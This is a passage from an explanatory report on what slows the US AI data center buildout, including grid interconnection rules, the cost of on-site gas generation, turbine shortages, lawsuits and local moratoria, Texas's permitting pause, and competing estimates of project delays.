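| MISO (Midwest and South) | $100 | $250,000 nonrefundable fee; customer pays for upgrades even if it never builds |
| NYISO (New York) | $200 | |
| ISO New England | $250 | $50,000 fee and $150,000 study deposit |

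Headwaters Wire's *ISO New England files FERC proposal for large loads like data centers* (2026) reports the same terms for New England, where the new process would start in June 2027.

The usefulness of the service depends heavily on the trigger prices. A price of $250 usually means the grid is under strain, but $25 is an ordinary price for wholesale electricity, so a non-firm data center in the central states could lose power very often. Leaving a gigawatt of chips idle would cost about $1 million an hour, or $1,000 per MWh, far more than any of these prices. Most AI companies would rather pay for expensive electricity than shut down, but these rules wouldn't give non-firm customers that option.

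The payment rules probably remove more phantom requests than the fees do. A speculator might risk $250,000 on a site that could sell for millions, but would be much less willing to promise to pay for a substation. In SPP, the $25 million limit is the lower one for any site above 50 MW, so a gigawatt data center that needed $200 million of upgrades would have to find at least $175 million elsewhere.

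PJM proposed the largest change to the study process. Under its "Fast Energization" plan, PJM would study power plants and large loads together and cut the expected time from two years to one, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Plan Would Cut Interconnection Process Time in Half* (2026). Data centers could also get temporary service while the utility builds their upgrades. Those on the faster services would have to cut their demand within five minutes of a request from PJM. Gayed reports that missing one request would bring a 120-day suspension, and missing a second would end the service.

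Studying both together makes sense because a power plant next to a data center may need fewer new lines than either would alone. But the benefits are years away. PJM asked FERC to decide within 120 days, by mid-March 2027. The new process would start in late 2027, and the first group of projects would finish it in 2029, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *PJM Fast Energization* (2026). If power plants then needed about another three years to open, the first would start producing electricity around 2032.

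PJM acknowledges that new power plants and transmission lines are coming online too slowly to meet demand, and that its planners can influence only how quickly they study these projects. Even if a data center's study took one year instead of two, someone would still have to build the power plant to supply it.

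## Can data centers generate their own power instead of waiting?

Many developers now plan to build their own power plants next to their data centers. On-site generation usually costs more than grid power, but it can start years sooner. Cleanview's *Bypassing the Grid* reports that a grid connection can take up to seven years and identifies 46 planned US data centers that would generate their own power. Together they would have 56 GW of capacity, about 30% of the total planned for US data centers. Developers announced about 50 GW of that in 2025.

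### What a month of waiting costs

In November 2025, Epoch AI estimated that an AI data center costs $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, and its newer estimate is $38 billion. Other estimates range from the broker Bernstein's $35 billion to Nvidia's $50–60 billion, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025).

Epoch AI also calculates a yearly cost, which spreads the construction cost over the life of the equipment and adds interest and running costs. For 1 GW of IT power, it comes to $8.5 billion, of which roughly $7.8 billion pays for the chips, the building and other equipment. The total would be $13 billion if the chips lasted three years and $7 billion if they lasted seven.

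Electricity is a small part of the total. Epoch AI assumes that cooling and other equipment add 14% to the power the computers draw, that the site runs at 71% of its capacity on average, and that grid power costs 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour (kWh). On these assumptions, the site uses about 7,090 GWh a year, which costs about $590 million.

*What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) estimates that a power plant for an off-grid site of this size costs about $5 billion. At the 13% a year that Epoch AI uses for buildings, that is $650 million a year. For the running costs, suppose the plant burns 9,500 British thermal units (BTU) of gas per kWh, gas costs $4 per million BTU, and maintenance costs one cent per kWh.

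| Yearly cost | Grid power | On-site gas plant |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity bill | $590 million | – |
| Power plant, with interest | – | $650 million |
| Gas | – | $270 million |
| Maintenance | – | $70 million |
| Total | $590 million | $990 million |

On these assumptions, on-site power costs an extra $400 million a year, which makes the whole data center about 5% more expensive to own and run. A cloud company can earn $10–12 billion a year from a gigawatt of AI computers, according to *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2025). Each month of waiting therefore costs the company about $900 million in revenue, more than twice the extra annual cost of on-site power.

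A developer who hasn't bought the chips yet loses less than the missed revenue, because waiting also postpones the spending. With annual revenue of $11 billion and costs of $8.5 billion, the lost profit is about $210 million a month. On-site power is still worth it if the plant has a use after the grid connection arrives. If the developer ran the plant for two years and then scrapped it, the extra cost would be about $4.5 billion, against $5 billion in profit from opening early. If the wait were only one year, a developer who scrapped the plant would lose money. In practice, the developer can keep the plant as backup power or sell it.

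AI companies that sell access to their own models stand to earn much more. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that a gigawatt can bring in $100 billion a year, which would pay for the power plant in less than three weeks. That figure applies to chips that serve paying customers all the time, but AI companies also use many of their chips for training, which earns nothing until later.

### xAI's power plant in Memphis

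When xAI's first Memphis data center opened in 2024, it could reportedly draw only 8 MW from the grid. xAI installed 422 MW of gas turbines to run it while the utility upgraded the connection, according to Works in Progress' *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*. xAI planned to switch to grid power after the upgrade and keep the turbines for emergencies.

xAI avoided the wait for new turbines by renting them. Pandey and colleagues report that it used 16 MW turbines, small enough to travel on ordinary trucks, and 34 truck-mounted gas engines. Crews can install such machines in weeks. But rental companies own a limited number of them, so most of the developers who copied xAI have had to order new equipment.

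Running the site on turbines was harder than xAI expected. The chips' power use jumped by 10 to 20 MW several times a second, according to Holbrook and colleagues, and swings like that can wear out a turbine's shaft. xAI added 150 MW of Tesla batteries to smooth out the swings.

For its second Memphis data center, xAI put the power plant across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. The state let the plant's turbines run for up to 12 months without an air permit because it considered them temporary. Opponents are challenging that decision in federal court. In March 2026, the state approved a permanent 1.2 GW plant with 41 turbines.

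### Turbines, engines, fuel cells and solar

About 75% of the on-site equipment that Cleanview could identify runs on natural gas. The table uses Pandey and colleagues' figures from December 2025, except for the size and lead time of large turbines. The size comes from Holbrook and colleagues, and the lead time comes from *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026).

| Technology | Size of one unit | Cost per kW | Lead time | Installation |
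|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small turbines adapted from jet engines | 30–60 MW | $1,700–2,000 | 18–36 months | 2–4 weeks |
| Small industrial turbines | 5–50 MW | $1,500–1,800 | 12–36 months | Weeks for truck-mounted units |
| Gas engines | 3–20 MW | $1,700–2,000 | 15–24 months | Weeks to 10 months |
| Fuel cells | 0.3 MW | $3,000–4,000 | Not given | Weeks |
| Large turbines | About 400 MW | Not given | 3–4 years | About 2 years |

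Large gas turbines burn the least fuel per unit of electricity when paired with a steam turbine that captures their exhaust heat. Utilities have traditionally preferred them, but they take the longest to install. Data center developers generally buy whatever arrives first, even if it burns more fuel. For one site in Ohio, the energy company Williams combined four kinds of turbine and engine to supply Meta with 200 MW.

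Reliability adds to the cost of on-site power. The US grid supplies power 99.93% of the time, or all but about six hours a year. A single power plant needs spare turbines to match that. In an example from Pandey and colleagues, a 200 MW site has nine 30 MW turbines. Seven run, one starts if another fails, and one is free for maintenance. The developer therefore buys 35% more capacity than the site uses. With 400 MW turbines, a single failure could shut down the site, so the developer might need a second power plant.

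Spares are cheaper to keep when the engines are small, but the engines need constant maintenance. A 2 GW plant might have 500 of them, and if each needed minor servicing every 2,000 hours, mechanics would do about 40 services a week.

AI companies have reduced the need for spares by accepting more outages. Many of Meta's own AI data centers have no backup generators and are meant to have power only 99% of the time, according to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues. That target allows almost 88 hours of outages a year.

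A small grid connection can also help. Under rules that took effect in Texas in July 2026, a 1,000 MW data center could agree never to draw more than 100 MW from the grid and generate the rest itself. The developer could start using the 100 MW without waiting for the grid upgrades needed to supply all 1,000 MW, but 100 MW would not keep the whole site running if its own power plant failed.

Fuel cells cost roughly twice as much as turbines but emit very little pollution other than carbon dioxide, so they are easier to permit. They are unproven on a large scale. At the end of 2025, the biggest plants using Bloom's type of fuel cell produced only tens of megawatts. Owners also have to replace the cells every five or six years.

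Fuel cells also make short circuits more dangerous at an off-grid site. During a short circuit, an engine or turbine produces a surge of five to ten times its normal current, which trips the circuit breakers. The electronics that connect fuel cells, batteries and solar panels limit the surge to at most about twice the normal current, which may not be enough to trip them. Developers can fix this by adding large spinning machines called synchronous condensers, at extra cost.

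Solar power with batteries needs no gas supply or air permits. But a 1 GW data center would need 4 to 7 GW of panels to get through nights and winters. Dwarkesh Podcast estimates that this would take 20,000 acres and 30,000 workers, or perhaps 6,000 acres and a few thousand workers with panels that don't follow the sun.

The existing example is a tiny data center in Sparks, Nevada, which the developer Crusoe and the battery recycler Redwood Materials run on 12 MW of solar panels and used car batteries, with the grid as backup. According to Holbrook and colleagues, Crusoe reported that the data center was available 99.2% of the time over seven months. At that rate it would be down for about 70 hours a year, which many AI companies might now accept.

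### The turbine shortage

Orders and reservations for GE Vernova's gas turbines grew from 62 GW in September 2025 (GE Vernova, 2025) to 116 GW in June 2026 (GE Vernova, 2026). The company is now taking reservations for delivery in 2031 (Martucci, 2026). Someone who orders one of these turbines today may wait as long for it as for a grid connection.

GE Vernova shipped only 3 GW of turbines in the second quarter of 2026 and signed up another 20 GW, according to Jaffe (2026). At that pace, it would take almost ten years to clear the existing backlog. The company has promised to raise production to 24 GW a year, which would cut this to about five years. Its main competitors, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi, have backlogs of 69 GW and 35 GW. Siemens Energy plans to raise production from about 20 GW a year to more than 30 GW by 2028–2030, and Mitsubishi plans a 30% increase.

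These plans are modest because manufacturers remember the last collapse in demand. GE shipped more than 60 GW of turbines in 2001, just before that collapse, so even 24 GW a year would be less than half its peak. The companies that cast turbine blades are even more cautious. There are only four in the West, they also supply jet engine makers, and they are much smaller than their customers.

AI companies could afford to fund a faster expansion of turbine manufacturing. Dwarkesh Podcast calculates that paying $200 billion instead of $100 billion for 100 GW of turbines would cover 20 years of the three big manufacturers' investment at current rates. But a blade maker needs decades of orders to justify building a factory, and a high price today doesn't guarantee them.

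Engine makers are expanding faster. Between 2025 and 2030, INNIO plans to expand from 3.5 GW to about 10 GW a year, which means growing by about 23% annually. Caterpillar is raising its output of large engines to nearly three times the 2024 level. Holbrook and colleagues report that the number of manufacturers with large orders from off-grid data centers rose from 12 to 22 over the past year.

Speculators have joined the turbine queue, as they have the grid queues. Some buyers have reserved turbines with no data center to power, then sold their places. In one public deal, the buyer paid 16% above the original price for a place, or 46% more once all costs were included. This can easily be worth it for a developer, because even if the entire $5 billion power plant cost 46% more, the extra $2.3 billion would equal about two and a half months of cloud revenue.

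### Gas supply and permits

A developer that plans to generate power from gas needs a contract that guarantees delivery, because other customers may already have reserved the capacity of a nearby pipeline. It often needs a new connecting pipeline as well. The Nexus Hubbard campus has contracted for enough gas to run about 750 MW of engines but has applied for an air permit for 5,230 MW, about seven times as much. It may sign more gas contracts later, but the permit application is weak evidence of how much power the campus will actually have.

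A new gas pipeline can take longer to complete than the power plant it supplies. A 13-mile pipeline in Louisiana, which will supply the utility's gas plants for Meta's Hyperion campus, should take 19 months from its federal application to its opening in February 2028. At Project Jupiter, where approvals held up the pipeline, Holbrook and colleagues now expect the first gas in April or May 2027 and full power in mid-2028. Building is easier in Texas because a pipeline within the state needs fewer approvals, and several developers there are building their own. A single landowner can still force a private pipeline in Texas to take another route.

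An air permit for on-site generation can take a year or more even in the faster states, according to Pandey and colleagues, but the time depends heavily on the technology. Texas authorized a proposed 560 MW fuel cell plant in 26 days.

On-site plants also need transformers and switchgear, so they don't avoid the shortage of electrical equipment. Gas engines make the labor shortage worse too, because installing them takes electricians who could otherwise work on the data center.

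### Does on-site power remove the constraint or move it?

By September 2026, companies had placed firm orders for 75 GW of generators for AI data centers, including about 20 GW in the second quarter, according to Holbrook and colleagues. Some of that capacity will not power computers. At one campus in Shackelford County, Texas, 2.3 GW of engines will supply 1.4 GW of IT power, with the rest covering cooling and spare capacity. At that ratio, 75 GW of generators would support about 46 GW of computers. Holbrook and colleagues expect on-site power to supply about 3 GW by the end of 2026, so most of the ordered capacity is still unproven.

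Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that the US grid is adding only about 15 GW of dependable capacity a year, and they expect on-site generation to power well over half of new American data centers from 2028. They think developers got around the turbine shortage far more easily than many people had feared. These forecasts come from SemiAnalysis, which sells data on this market, but others are also optimistic. The Institute for Progress had already called on-site generation the most viable near-term option for very large AI sites. Epoch AI researchers argued in December 2025 that power is less of a bottleneck than people think, according to the organization's *AI energy use*.

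Works in Progress considers off-grid power a temporary solution, because the grid is more reliable and, on average, cheaper. It presents fixing the interconnection queue as the lasting solution. Most on-site plants are meant to supply power while data centers wait for a grid connection, although Meta has designed its Ohio campus never to connect.

A company with enough money can generate power on site instead of waiting for a grid connection, but across the country, this mostly shifts the limit to how many generators factories can make. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect American data centers to need more than 50 GW of on-site equipment a year by 2029. That is nearly as much as GE Vernova and Siemens Energy together plan to produce for all their customers worldwide.

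Data centers also compete with utilities for turbines. An order that takes a turbine from a utility may delay a power plant for the grid, and it mainly changes who gets power first. Utilities buy relatively few gas engines, so data centers compete with them less for those, and an order that leads an engine maker to expand adds to the country's total power supply.

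## How much can lawsuits and local bans stop?

A developer who generates power on site can skip the wait for a grid connection, but the project still needs approvals, and a gas plant gives neighbors more to object to. Opponents can ask a court to overturn an approval or persuade officials to stop granting approvals altogether.

### How a lawsuit delays a project

The most direct way for a lawsuit to stop construction is an injunction, a court order to halt work while the case continues. Before granting one, a judge considers how likely the opponents are to win and whether construction would do damage that money could not repair later. Clearing an old forest might count as such damage, but noise from a building that won't open for two years probably wouldn't.

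If opponents win a lawsuit, the judge usually sends the approval back to the agency or council that gave it. Construction has to stop if the judge also cancels the approval, but the developer may lose no time if the judge leaves it in force while officials fix their mistake.

A lawsuit can also delay a project before any ruling, because lenders may wait for the outcome. Suppose a case will take two years, the opponents have a 20% chance of winning, and a win would make the building worthless. On the earlier estimates, a gigawatt data center costs about $12 billion, excluding servers and networking, which the company could use elsewhere. Each year of waiting costs about $2.5 billion in lost profit. A company that builds with its own money during the case has an expected loss of $2.4 billion (20% of $12 billion), while waiting would cost it $5 billion, so it should keep building. A lender charging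 7% a year would earn about 14% over the two years but face a 20% chance of losing most of the loan, so it will wait. The same lawsuit can therefore stop a small developer that needs a loan but barely slow a company as rich as Amazon.

### How often NEPA lawsuits succeed

Most data center lawsuits are too recent to have an outcome, so the best statistics come from older cases under NEPA, the federal environmental review law.

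The Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that favors faster permitting, studied 387 NEPA cases that federal appeals courts decided between 2013 and 2022. Its report, *Understanding NEPA Litigation* (2024), found that agencies won about 80% of them. On average, a case ended 4.2 years after the agency published the disputed review. The institute concluded that these lawsuits mostly delay projects that the courts eventually allow.

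The 4.2 years include time before anyone has sued, and without an injunction the developer may be building throughout, so the figure doesn't measure how long construction stopped. The sample also leaves out cases that ended in a trial court or a settlement, which tend to be shorter.

Defenders of NEPA reply that lawsuits are rare, which is true of NEPA decisions overall but not of large projects. The legal scholars John Ruple and Kayla Race reviewed 1,499 federal cases from 2001 to 2013 in *Measuring the NEPA Litigation Burden* (2020), and estimated that opponents challenged about one in 450 NEPA decisions. The great majority of those decisions were too minor to attract a challenge. Michael Bennon and Devon Wilson of Stanford looked only at large projects in *NEPA Litigation over Large Energy and Transport Infrastructure Projects* (2023). Of 355 projects whose impact statements agencies finished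 between 2010 and 2018, 28% faced a lawsuit, including nearly two thirds of the solar farms.

For a long power line or a gas pipeline, the 28% is the better guide. If agencies won 80% of those cases too, opponents would defeat the approvals of only about 6% of large projects. Agencies also write longer reviews to protect themselves in court, an effect that none of these figures include. The Supreme Court's 2025 railway ruling should lead to shorter reviews and help agencies win more often.

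Few data centers need a NEPA review themselves, so most of the lawsuits against them rely on other laws.

### The case over xAI's turbines

In April 2026, the NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued over the gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, that power xAI's Colossus 2 (*NAACP v. X.AI*). The Clean Air Act lets private groups sue over violations when the government has not acted. According to *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026), the complaint describes at least 27 turbines that xAI installed without permits. Together they could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, nearly seven times the usual 250-ton threshold for a major source.

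xAI's defense is that it relied on the state, which had exempted the turbines not only as temporary but also as mobile, because they sat on trailers.

The US Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case but took no position on whether xAI had broken the law. According to Arnold & Porter, it argued that a private lawsuit could not continue over the executive branch's objections, and cited military operations that use xAI's technology. If courts accepted this argument, the federal government could end any such lawsuit against a project it favored.

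On October 19, the trial court let the U.S. Justice Department join the NAACP's pollution lawsuit against xAI but rejected its attempt to end the case, according to *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026) by Earthjustice, which represents the NAACP. The department then filed a claim against the NAACP, asking the court to declare that the government can end the lawsuit, according to *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI* (Moltzen, 2026).

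On October 30 the judge also refused xAI's request to dismiss the case and ruled that the turbines are not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's rules. The ruling does not settle whether xAI violated the Clean Air Act, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026), but it removes one of the company's main defenses.

Colossus 2 had by then been operating for a year, so the lawsuit had not delayed its opening, but it could still be expensive. The NAACP is asking for penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. If the court counted each of the 27 turbines as a separate violation and imposed the maximum for a full year, xAI would owe about $1.2 billion. On the earlier estimates, a cloud company would make roughly that much profit in a year from the computers those turbines could run. The largest possible penalty could cancel out the gain from opening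 a year early. A judge can impose far less, though, and may give xAI credit for having asked the regulator first.

The October 30 ruling may matter more to developers who planned to copy xAI. It doesn't bind courts in other states, but a lender would now have good reason to ask for a permit before financing a site with trailer-mounted turbines.

### Rezonings and missing reviews

Opponents most often challenge local zoning decisions, according to Arnold & Porter. They have had some success with complaints about procedure, which don't require them to prove that a data center would harm anyone.

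In December 2023, Prince William County, Virginia, approved three rezonings for a huge data center development. The Virginia Court of Appeals held in 2026 that the rezonings were invalid because the county had advertised the proposed ordinances before the public could read them and had not given people enough time to respond. Proper notice would have taken a few more weeks, but the mistake left the developers without valid zoning more than two years after the vote. The county could advertise correctly and vote again, but by then its board might have new members, and the opponents would have had years to organize.

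The Minnesota ruling of June 2026 was less drastic. The city had skipped a full environmental impact statement, and it can now either look for better reasons for skipping it or order one. Arnold & Porter lists the ruling as nonprecedential, so other Minnesota courts don't have to follow it.

Similar cases were still pending in August, including a suit by the Sierra Club, an environmental organization, against Wisconsin's natural resources department. Some of these suits claim that officials reviewed a data center without also reviewing the power plant or other facilities it depends on. If courts agreed, developers could no longer shorten a review by splitting one campus into several applications.

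These wins do not show that opponents usually succeed in state courts, because lawyers write about unusual rulings and opponents who lose zoning cases in county court rarely make the news.

### Noise and water

In a nuisance claim, someone argues that a neighbor's activity makes it unreasonably hard to use or enjoy their property. In *Haley v. X.AI*, residents want to sue on behalf of more than 10,000 people over low-frequency noise and vibration from the gas turbines that power a data center. The case was in its early stages in August 2026. Developers can reduce both noise and vibration by using quieter equipment and building farther from homes, so a case like this is more likely to end in payments and sound barriers than in the data center closing.

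Lawsuits about water mostly concern pollution, although public debate is mostly about how much water data centers use. In Oregon, residents accused Amazon of adding to the nitrates in their well water. Evaporative cooling concentrates nitrates already in the water, and the wastewater can carry them into the ground. In June 2026 a federal court gave preliminary approval to a settlement that reportedly provides $20.5 million for clean drinking water, about 0.05% of the cost of a gigawatt AI data center.

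In May 2026, people living next to a data center campus in Georgia gave notice that they intended to sue under the Clean Water Act, alleging that rain was washing mud off more than 350 acres of cleared land. If a court stopped work until the developer controlled the runoff, the delay would come at the start of the project, when nothing else could go ahead.

### Developers who sue over bans

Developers have also sued over moratoria in North Carolina, Ohio, Texas and elsewhere, according to Arnold & Porter. They typically argue that state law doesn't let the county or city impose a moratorium, or that officials skipped the required notice and hearing. Some add that the moratorium takes their property without compensation. In California, a developer accuses officials in the city of Imperial of retaliating against it for exercising its right to free speech.

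By August 2026 no court had ruled on the substance of these cases, but several local governments had withdrawn their moratoria or settled. Arnold & Porter cite the lawsuit against Hill County, Texas, as an example. Texas gives counties very little control over land use, which probably made that moratorium unusually hard to defend. A small county also has to consider the cost of fighting a much richer developer, even if it expects to win.

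### Why people oppose data centers

In a June 2026 poll by Heatmap Pro, seven in ten Americans opposed data centers near their homes (Rogelberg 2026, *Data center hate is snowballing*). The research firm Data Center Watch counted 833 active opposition groups at the end of March, up from 396 three months earlier.

Many opponents worry about their electricity bills. Rogelberg cites studies projecting that data centers will raise wholesale electricity costs by 6% to 29% by the end of the decade. Families get little in return for paying more so that a company can connect sooner. Others object to air pollution from gas generators, noise, or heavy water use in places that already have droughts. Republicans who oppose data centers also tend to mention property values and the changing character of rural areas.

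Another common complaint is secrecy. Some technology companies use shell companies to keep their names out of public filings, as The Texas Tribune reports, and residents and even county officials often learn about a project too late to influence it. Crusoe, which is building the Abilene data center, told state grid officials that it usually starts talking to the local community after it has secured the land and begun choosing contractors and arranging financing. Developers have a reason to wait, because publicity can drive up the price of land. But by the time residents hear about the project, the developer has spent so much that it will be reluctant to change anything important.

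Kevin O'Leary, an investor backing a $100 billion data center project in Utah, has claimed that Chinese entities are paying national opposition groups. Experts told Rogelberg that there is little evidence for this claim and that the opposition is organic.

Developers can deal with some of these objections by paying for things like grid upgrades, quieter fans or cooling systems that use less water. Spending an extra $100 million on the neighbors would raise the total cost of a gigawatt site by about 0.3%. Money does much less to win over people who distrust the company or don't want AI at all.

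### Local moratoria

According to Arnold & Porter, one tracker counted 80 new local moratoria in June 2026, compared with 59 in all of 2025. Most states now have at least one. The firm also cites a July count by Heatmap News of more than 530 local laws that aim to ban or restrict data centers.

The United States has about 39,000 counties, cities, towns and townships, so the 530 laws come from at most 1.4% of them. The laws matter more than that share suggests, because most of these places have no large site near a high-voltage line. However, many of the laws only add restrictions, and a moratorium usually expires after some months unless officials renew it or replace it with permanent rules.

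About a dozen states have considered moratoria. Bills in Maine and Oklahoma failed. New York's legislature passed a one-year pause on permits for large data centers, and the state paused its permits on July 14. The pause affects only projects that still needed a state permit on that date, not every data center proposed in New York.

### How many projects did Texas halt?

Texas matters more than any other state here because about a quarter of the AI infrastructure planned in the United States would go there (Bickerton, *Texas hits brakes on data centers*, 2026). On August 3, 2026, Governor Greg Abbott told ERCOT and the state's utility commission to stop approving grid connections for data centers until ERCOT had audited the projects. Reports of the number of projects range from about 300 (KERA News, *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals*, 2026) to 1,800 (TechSpot, *Texas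 hits pause on 1,800 data center projects*, 2026).

Both numbers are real, but they measure different things. ABC13 Houston's *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data centers* (2026) explains the first and last rows of the table, and The Gilmer Mirror's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026) explains the middle row.

| Projects | What the number covers | Power requested |
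|---|---|---|
| 250 to 300 | Projects in ERCOT's first group study, which the audit covered | 200 GW |
| 465 | Projects that ERCOT asked about their effects on local communities | Not given |
| More than 1,800 | All large loads in the queue, about 90% of them data centers | More than 474 GW |

The lower number is the better measure of what the pause could delay, because only the projects in the first group were close to getting a connection. Formally, the pause applied to every data center in the queue until the audit ended, but many of the others have no financing and no tenant.

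Even those 250 to 300 projects may have lost little time. ERCOT had already planned to check them during the study, so the governor's order mainly moved the checks to the beginning and added some questions. In August ERCOT still expected to finish the study by its original deadline in April 2027. At least 43 data center companies publicly supported the governor's approach, which they probably wouldn't have done if they had expected it to stop their projects. Cobler (2026) reported in *Data center audit lacks specifics* that policy watchers also doubted the audit would slow the industry much.

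On September 21 Abbott extended the pause to environmental permits. This could also affect off-grid projects, which need air permits for their gas plants. At first, the order didn't stop permitting. Two advocacy groups found 35 permitting actions for data centers in the following weeks, according to *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott’s Pause, Report Finds* (Baddour, 2026). The state's environmental agency said it had suspended those permits. It then shut down its automated filing system and made applicants file on paper.

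Abbott lost the election on November 3, and ten days later his office told the agency that ERCOT had finished collecting information. The agency resumed reviewing permits after a pause of less than eight weeks. If the 35 actions over about four weeks reflect the normal pace, a pause that worked from the first day would have delayed roughly 65 permits, some covering only stormwater at construction sites. Focal News' *Texas Resumes Data Center Permits After Abbott's Pause* (2026) reports that one of the first approvals afterward was an air permit for a $24 billion SpaceX data center.

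The next pause could be more serious. The governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, promised an "immediate moratorium" during the campaign and takes office in January. She wants approvals to stop until the legislature passes new protections, according to *Under Hinojosa, Texas data center approvals could stay paused* (Foxhall, 2026). These protections would include a ban on nondisclosure agreements and a requirement to hire licensed union workers, which would make projects more public or more expensive but would not forbid them.

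The Texas legislature meets from January to the end of May every other year. If the pause lasted for most of that session and delayed every planned data center in the state by five months, the average delay across the country would be about five weeks. The real delay would probably be shorter, because approved projects could continue and many others are waiting for turbines or transformers anyway. But if lawmakers can't agree on a bill, the pause could last much longer. Hinojosa may have trouble starting the pause at all, since Abbott appointed the commissioners who run the environmental agency and the utility commission, and they serve six-year terms.

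Some groups want more than a pause on approvals. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy organization, told Texas lawmakers that a "true moratorium" would also suspend construction, land purchases, zoning changes and tax breaks. Stopping construction would affect projects that Abbott's orders left alone, including those that already have permits, equipment and crews.

### Do bans stop real projects?

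Data Center Watch provides the most direct evidence that opposition has an effect. It counted at least 75 projects, worth more than $130 billion, that developers delayed or canceled in the first three months of 2026. Rogelberg reports that opposition in those months was on the same scale as in all of 2025.

The computing capacity this represents depends on what the $130 billion includes. At Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt, it would pay for about 3.4 GW. If developers reported only the cost of the buildings and their power and cooling equipment, it would pay for closer to 11 GW. Cleanview's figures imply that companies plan about 187 GW of data centers in the United States, so the affected projects are about 2% to 6% of that total. Losing that much every quarter would be a serious problem for the industry.

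But the count combines cancellations with delays, and a three-month delay is very different from a cancellation. It is also hard to know how many of the 75 projects would have gone ahead without any opposition. In North Carolina, the developer Natelli Investments withdrew its plan for a 250 MW data center after protests, petitions and crowded public meetings. It blamed changes to the zoning rules, which the protests may have caused. Other developers have problems with the grid or their financing, and they can blame local opposition for a project that was already failing.

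Skeptics reply that most bans are in places where nobody planned to build much. A rural county that interests no developers loses nothing by banning data centers, but its ban still counts toward the tracker's total. Data Center Watch's own report partly supports this, because it found that opponents sometimes organized in response to a rumor, before anyone had filed an application.

Some bans do affect places where developers plan to build, since developers are paying lawyers to fight the moratoria in Hill County and elsewhere. New projects are also moving out of established markets such as Northern Virginia into rural areas, so a ban in a county with no applications today may block projects that developers would have proposed in two years. Such a ban does not appear in a count of canceled projects, but it may push developers toward more expensive sites or sites with a longer wait for power.

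To measure the effect of bans, researchers would have to compare the capacity planned in each place before and after its ban passed, and check how much moved to a neighboring county. Without that comparison, no one can tell from the 80 moratoria in June or the $130 billion how much less the country will build. A developer that loses one site can usually look for another, though it typically loses the time already spent on land, zoning and grid studies. Finding another site is much harder when a whole state stops giving approvals, particularly one as large as Texas.

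## How far behind schedule is the AI data center buildout?

Comparing the data centers that open with the ones developers promised is a more direct test than counting bans. In spring 2026, several news outlets reported that half of the American data centers due that year faced delay or cancellation. By late 2026, many projects had missed their dates, but the United States was adding capacity faster than ever.

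Estimates of the delay differ widely. Sightline Climate (2026), which sells data on energy projects, expected 30% to 50% of the capacity due in 2026 to be delayed beyond that year. SynMax estimated from satellite images that about 40% of sites would finish more than three months late, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* (2026). Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026) forecast that 60% of the capacity due within one year and 50% of that due within two would open on time. But Knuhtsen and colleagues report that SemiAnalysis barely changed, over six months, its forecast for the end of 2026.

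| Source | What it compares | Area | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sightline Climate | Progress on large announced projects with their opening dates | World | 30–50% of 16 GW likely to miss 2026 |
| Tom's Hardware, on SynMax | Satellite images with company deadlines | US | About 40% of sites more than 3 months late |
| Goldman Sachs | Developers' schedules with past completion rates | US | 50–60% of capacity on time |
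| Knuhtsen and colleagues | SemiAnalysis's forecast with its own earlier forecast | North America | Change of about 1% for the largest companies' own sites, under 5% for leased ones |

The last row measures how much SemiAnalysis revised its forecast, not how late projects are. A forecaster who correctly assumed from the start that half of the promised capacity would not materialize would have no reason to revise, so SemiAnalysis's forecast could stay stable even if many promises were broken.

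### How the denominator creates the gap

The firms disagree in large part because they start with different lists of projects. When developers first announced their plans for 2026, SynMax counted nearly 600 projects totaling more than 30 GW. By April it considered only about 200 of them likely, totaling around 10 GW. The Register (2026) reported that the investment bank Jefferies counted 24 GW due in 2026, half of it under construction. Sightline's list had roughly 12 GW in the United States, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues.

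Suppose exactly 10 GW opens in the country in 2026. The share that is "missing" then depends entirely on the list:

| Starting list | Capacity due in 2026 | Share missing |
|---|---|---|
| All the claims SynMax first collected | 30 GW | 67% |
| Jefferies' count | 24 GW | 58% |
| Sightline's American projects | 12 GW | 17% |
| A forecast without doubtful projects (invented) | 10.5 GW | 5% |

Some lists include capacity that nobody had promised for 2026. Cloudburst, a developer in San Marcos, Texas, announced a 1.2 GW campus and planned to open the first 50 MW in 2026. Knuhtsen and colleagues found public estimates that treated the whole 1.2 GW as due that year. Anyone who relied on them would record a delay of at least 1,150 MW that never happened. (The first 50 MW will probably be late as well, because Cloudburst had not started on the shell by June.)

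Sightline's list must also be missing at least 30% of the data center capacity that opens. It covers 777 projects above 50 MW that developers have announced since January 2024 (Wang, *Data center outlook*, 2026). Sightline counts nearly 6 GW that opened worldwide in 2025 (Axios, *Global AI data center boom hits delays*, 2026), while Goldman Sachs counts 8.5 GW for the United States alone, and SynMax about 11 GW.

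Sightline's list is incomplete, and the projects on it may be unusually likely to slip. Knuhtsen and colleagues argue that it leans toward heavily publicized campuses by inexperienced developers. They also say that the two largest cloud companies alone had more than 5 GW under construction, while Sightline found only about 5 GW in total.

Sightline had a reasonable argument for pessimism, though. In February, about 11 GW of its 16 GW showed no sign of construction, and a typical project takes 12 to 18 months to build. According to Wang, 26% of the capacity expected in 2025 was delayed, although Latitude Media (2026) gives the 26% as a share of 110 projects rather than of capacity. Wang told Latitude Media that developers had planned the 2025 projects before the worst shortages of labor and equipment, so the 2026 projects would probably do worse.

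Sightline, SynMax and SemiAnalysis sell project data, so they benefit if customers believe public announcements are unreliable. That probably encourages strong claims, though it doesn't make any of them wrong.

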